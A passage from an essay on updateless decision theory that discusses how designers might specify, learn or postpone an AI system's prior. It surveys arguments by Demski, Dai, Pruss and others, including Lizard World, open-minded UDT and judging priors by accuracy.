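The commenter replied that uncertainty makes no difference if we are also sure that our true values are nosy. Demski recognized that the usual argument for making the system's choices depend on our values assumes that those values aren't nosy. He thought the real disagreement was over whether to maximize expected utility according to our explicit estimate of our values or to prefer a policy with a guarantee about the values themselves.

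However, his guarantee compares bargaining with updating, and the commenter was defending a third policy, always making rainbows. If people have nosy preferences for rainbows, that policy scores 200 and bargaining scores only 100, so bargaining is not better under every set of values. It protects puppy lovers but leaves rainbow lovers worse off, and on the commenter's assumptions the expected loss is slightly larger than the expected gain. Someone could still prefer to protect puppy lovers, but this would be a moral judgment about how to treat people whose values we might have misunderstood.

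Another commenter suggested a simpler fix, which is to tell the system to make its outputs match the pattern it observes in people, without asking it to promote that pattern everywhere. This would stop a possible set of values from influencing worlds where people don't hold it. But if people do have nosy preferences, the system would ignore part of what they want.

### Specifying, learning or postponing the prior

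Designers could specify a prior mathematically, for example by giving more weight to situations with shorter descriptions. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2026) finds such priors attractive for science because they favour regularities, such as all ravens being black, but he too thinks the big problem is choosing the language for the descriptions. Ideally the language's terms would match the real divisions in nature, but we don't know which language does this.

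Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, warned against building the universal prior into an AI, because the AI could then never believe in anything uncomputable, whatever it observed. He had tried basing the weights on descriptions in set theory, which covers far more of mathematics. Designers would still have to choose a version of set theory, though, and he doubted that any version could describe everything that might exist. Bruno Marchal replied that even Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, is enough to show that uncomputable things exist. However, a system can prove theorems about an uncomputable function and still give no weight to a world containing a machine that computes it.

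Another approach is to learn the prior from people. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* imagines that we have the correct human utility function, know how to build an updateless system, and lack only the prior. One speaker in its dialogue says the system should use our own prior. A broader prior would make it sacrifice our interests to worlds we don't believe in, while a better informed one might make it refuse trades between worlds even though we would endorse them. Since we don't know exactly what our prior is, the system would have to estimate it.

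Suppose the system narrows our prior down to two candidates, P₁ and P₂, and can discover which is ours. If it is updateless about this question, it may keep giving P₂ half the weight after learning that P₁ is correct, and this could lead it to choose a policy that is catastrophic according to P₁. The speakers agree that the system should update on which prior is ours, even if it doesn't update on other things.

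A commenter asked why any updating was necessary, and described two envelopes, one holding $100 and the other costing $10,000 to open. A long calculation reveals which is which. An updateless system opens the right envelope if it has time for the calculation, and otherwise opens neither. Demski answered that this works only when no hypothesis makes one world's payoffs depend on choices in another. In his example, Lizard World, lizards reward agents for behaving as if they updated. Like No-mega, the lizards can affect what an updateless agent does on Earth long after it has learned that they aren't there.

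In the discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, another commenter objected that we can't tell in advance which updates are safe, since some being might punish a system for learning which prior people endorse. Demski is willing to assume that this doesn't happen, as long as the resulting theory still copes fairly sensibly when it does. Even under that assumption, people have different priors. If these priors are beliefs, evidence and argument might resolve some of the differences, but if they are degrees of concern, the system has to balance them as it would balance people's other values.

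Giving the system a prior like ours would have a practical benefit. In *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, Dai suggests that evolution may have favoured people with similar priors because they can exchange conclusions without going through all the evidence. An AI with an unfamiliar prior might have to show us its evidence every time.

Matolcsi would leave the question until later. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, he hopes to settle his own prior during a "Long Reflection". He might use that time to do more philosophy, consult trusted AI advisers, enhance his intelligence and trade with people whose moral intuitions are stronger on other subjects. Until then he mostly tries to keep options open, for example by helping humanity keep control of AI.

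A person can postpone choosing a prior more easily than an updateless AI can. If the system uses a temporary prior to choose a complete policy, it has already settled how it will respond to the results of any later reflection. It will adopt a new prior only if doing so looks best by the temporary one. Its designers would have to make an exception to updatelessness, as they would for a system that learns our prior. Open-minded updatelessness, which Demski's essay defends, allows such exceptions. One of the people who proposed it explains that an agent could revise its prior after becoming aware of new possibilities or reflecting on the principles for choosing priors.

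Dai has long favoured allowing for this kind of reflection. In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), he wrote that a system programmed to maximize expected utility with the universal prior could never realize that the prior was wrong. He thought it might be slightly easier to work out how to program an AI to do philosophy than to solve most of the philosophical problems first. *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (November 2025) still lists probability theory and decision theory among the philosophical problems in AI risk that he had tried to make clearer to others.

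### Judging a prior by its accuracy

When Dai called the universal prior wrong in 2010, he suggested that it was objectively wrong, regardless of how human minds work. Many people would say the same of any bad prior. On this view, system B is mistaken about the coin, and its designers should correct the mistake.

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a standard for priors called pre-rationality, which roughly requires people to take account of how they got their priors. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* quotes Dai's complaint that this gives no guidance to a robot that starts with a flawed prior and wants to improve it. Even if the standard is correct, designers also need to know how to meet it.

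A speaker in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* appeals directly to accuracy, citing the philosopher Ben Levinstein's work on judging beliefs by how useful an agent expects them to be for later decisions. This method tends to produce scoring rules that give the agent's own beliefs the best expected score, so the agent has no reason to want a different prior. Demski's side of the dialogue replies that the argument applies only to alternatives the agent can fully describe. Alice can think Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers without knowing what they are, and she can think the same of her own future beliefs.

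Accuracy also can't be the only standard for an updateless agent's prior. In Omega's game, the most accurate weights are zero on heads and one on tails, and an agent with those weights refuses to pay. To defend a weight of one half, we need another standard. Demski suggests that a toss is fair if we can naturally see it as part of a series in which about half the tosses are heads and we can find no pattern to exploit.

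If the coin resembles others that have landed heads about half the time, that record gives designers a good reason to reject B's weight of 0.005. They can't weight different laws of physics this way, since we have no series of universes to examine. The record also doesn't require B to care about heads worlds in proportion to the frequency of heads. B could accept the whole record and still refuse to pay, so designers who want it to pay would have to give it a different weight before it starts.
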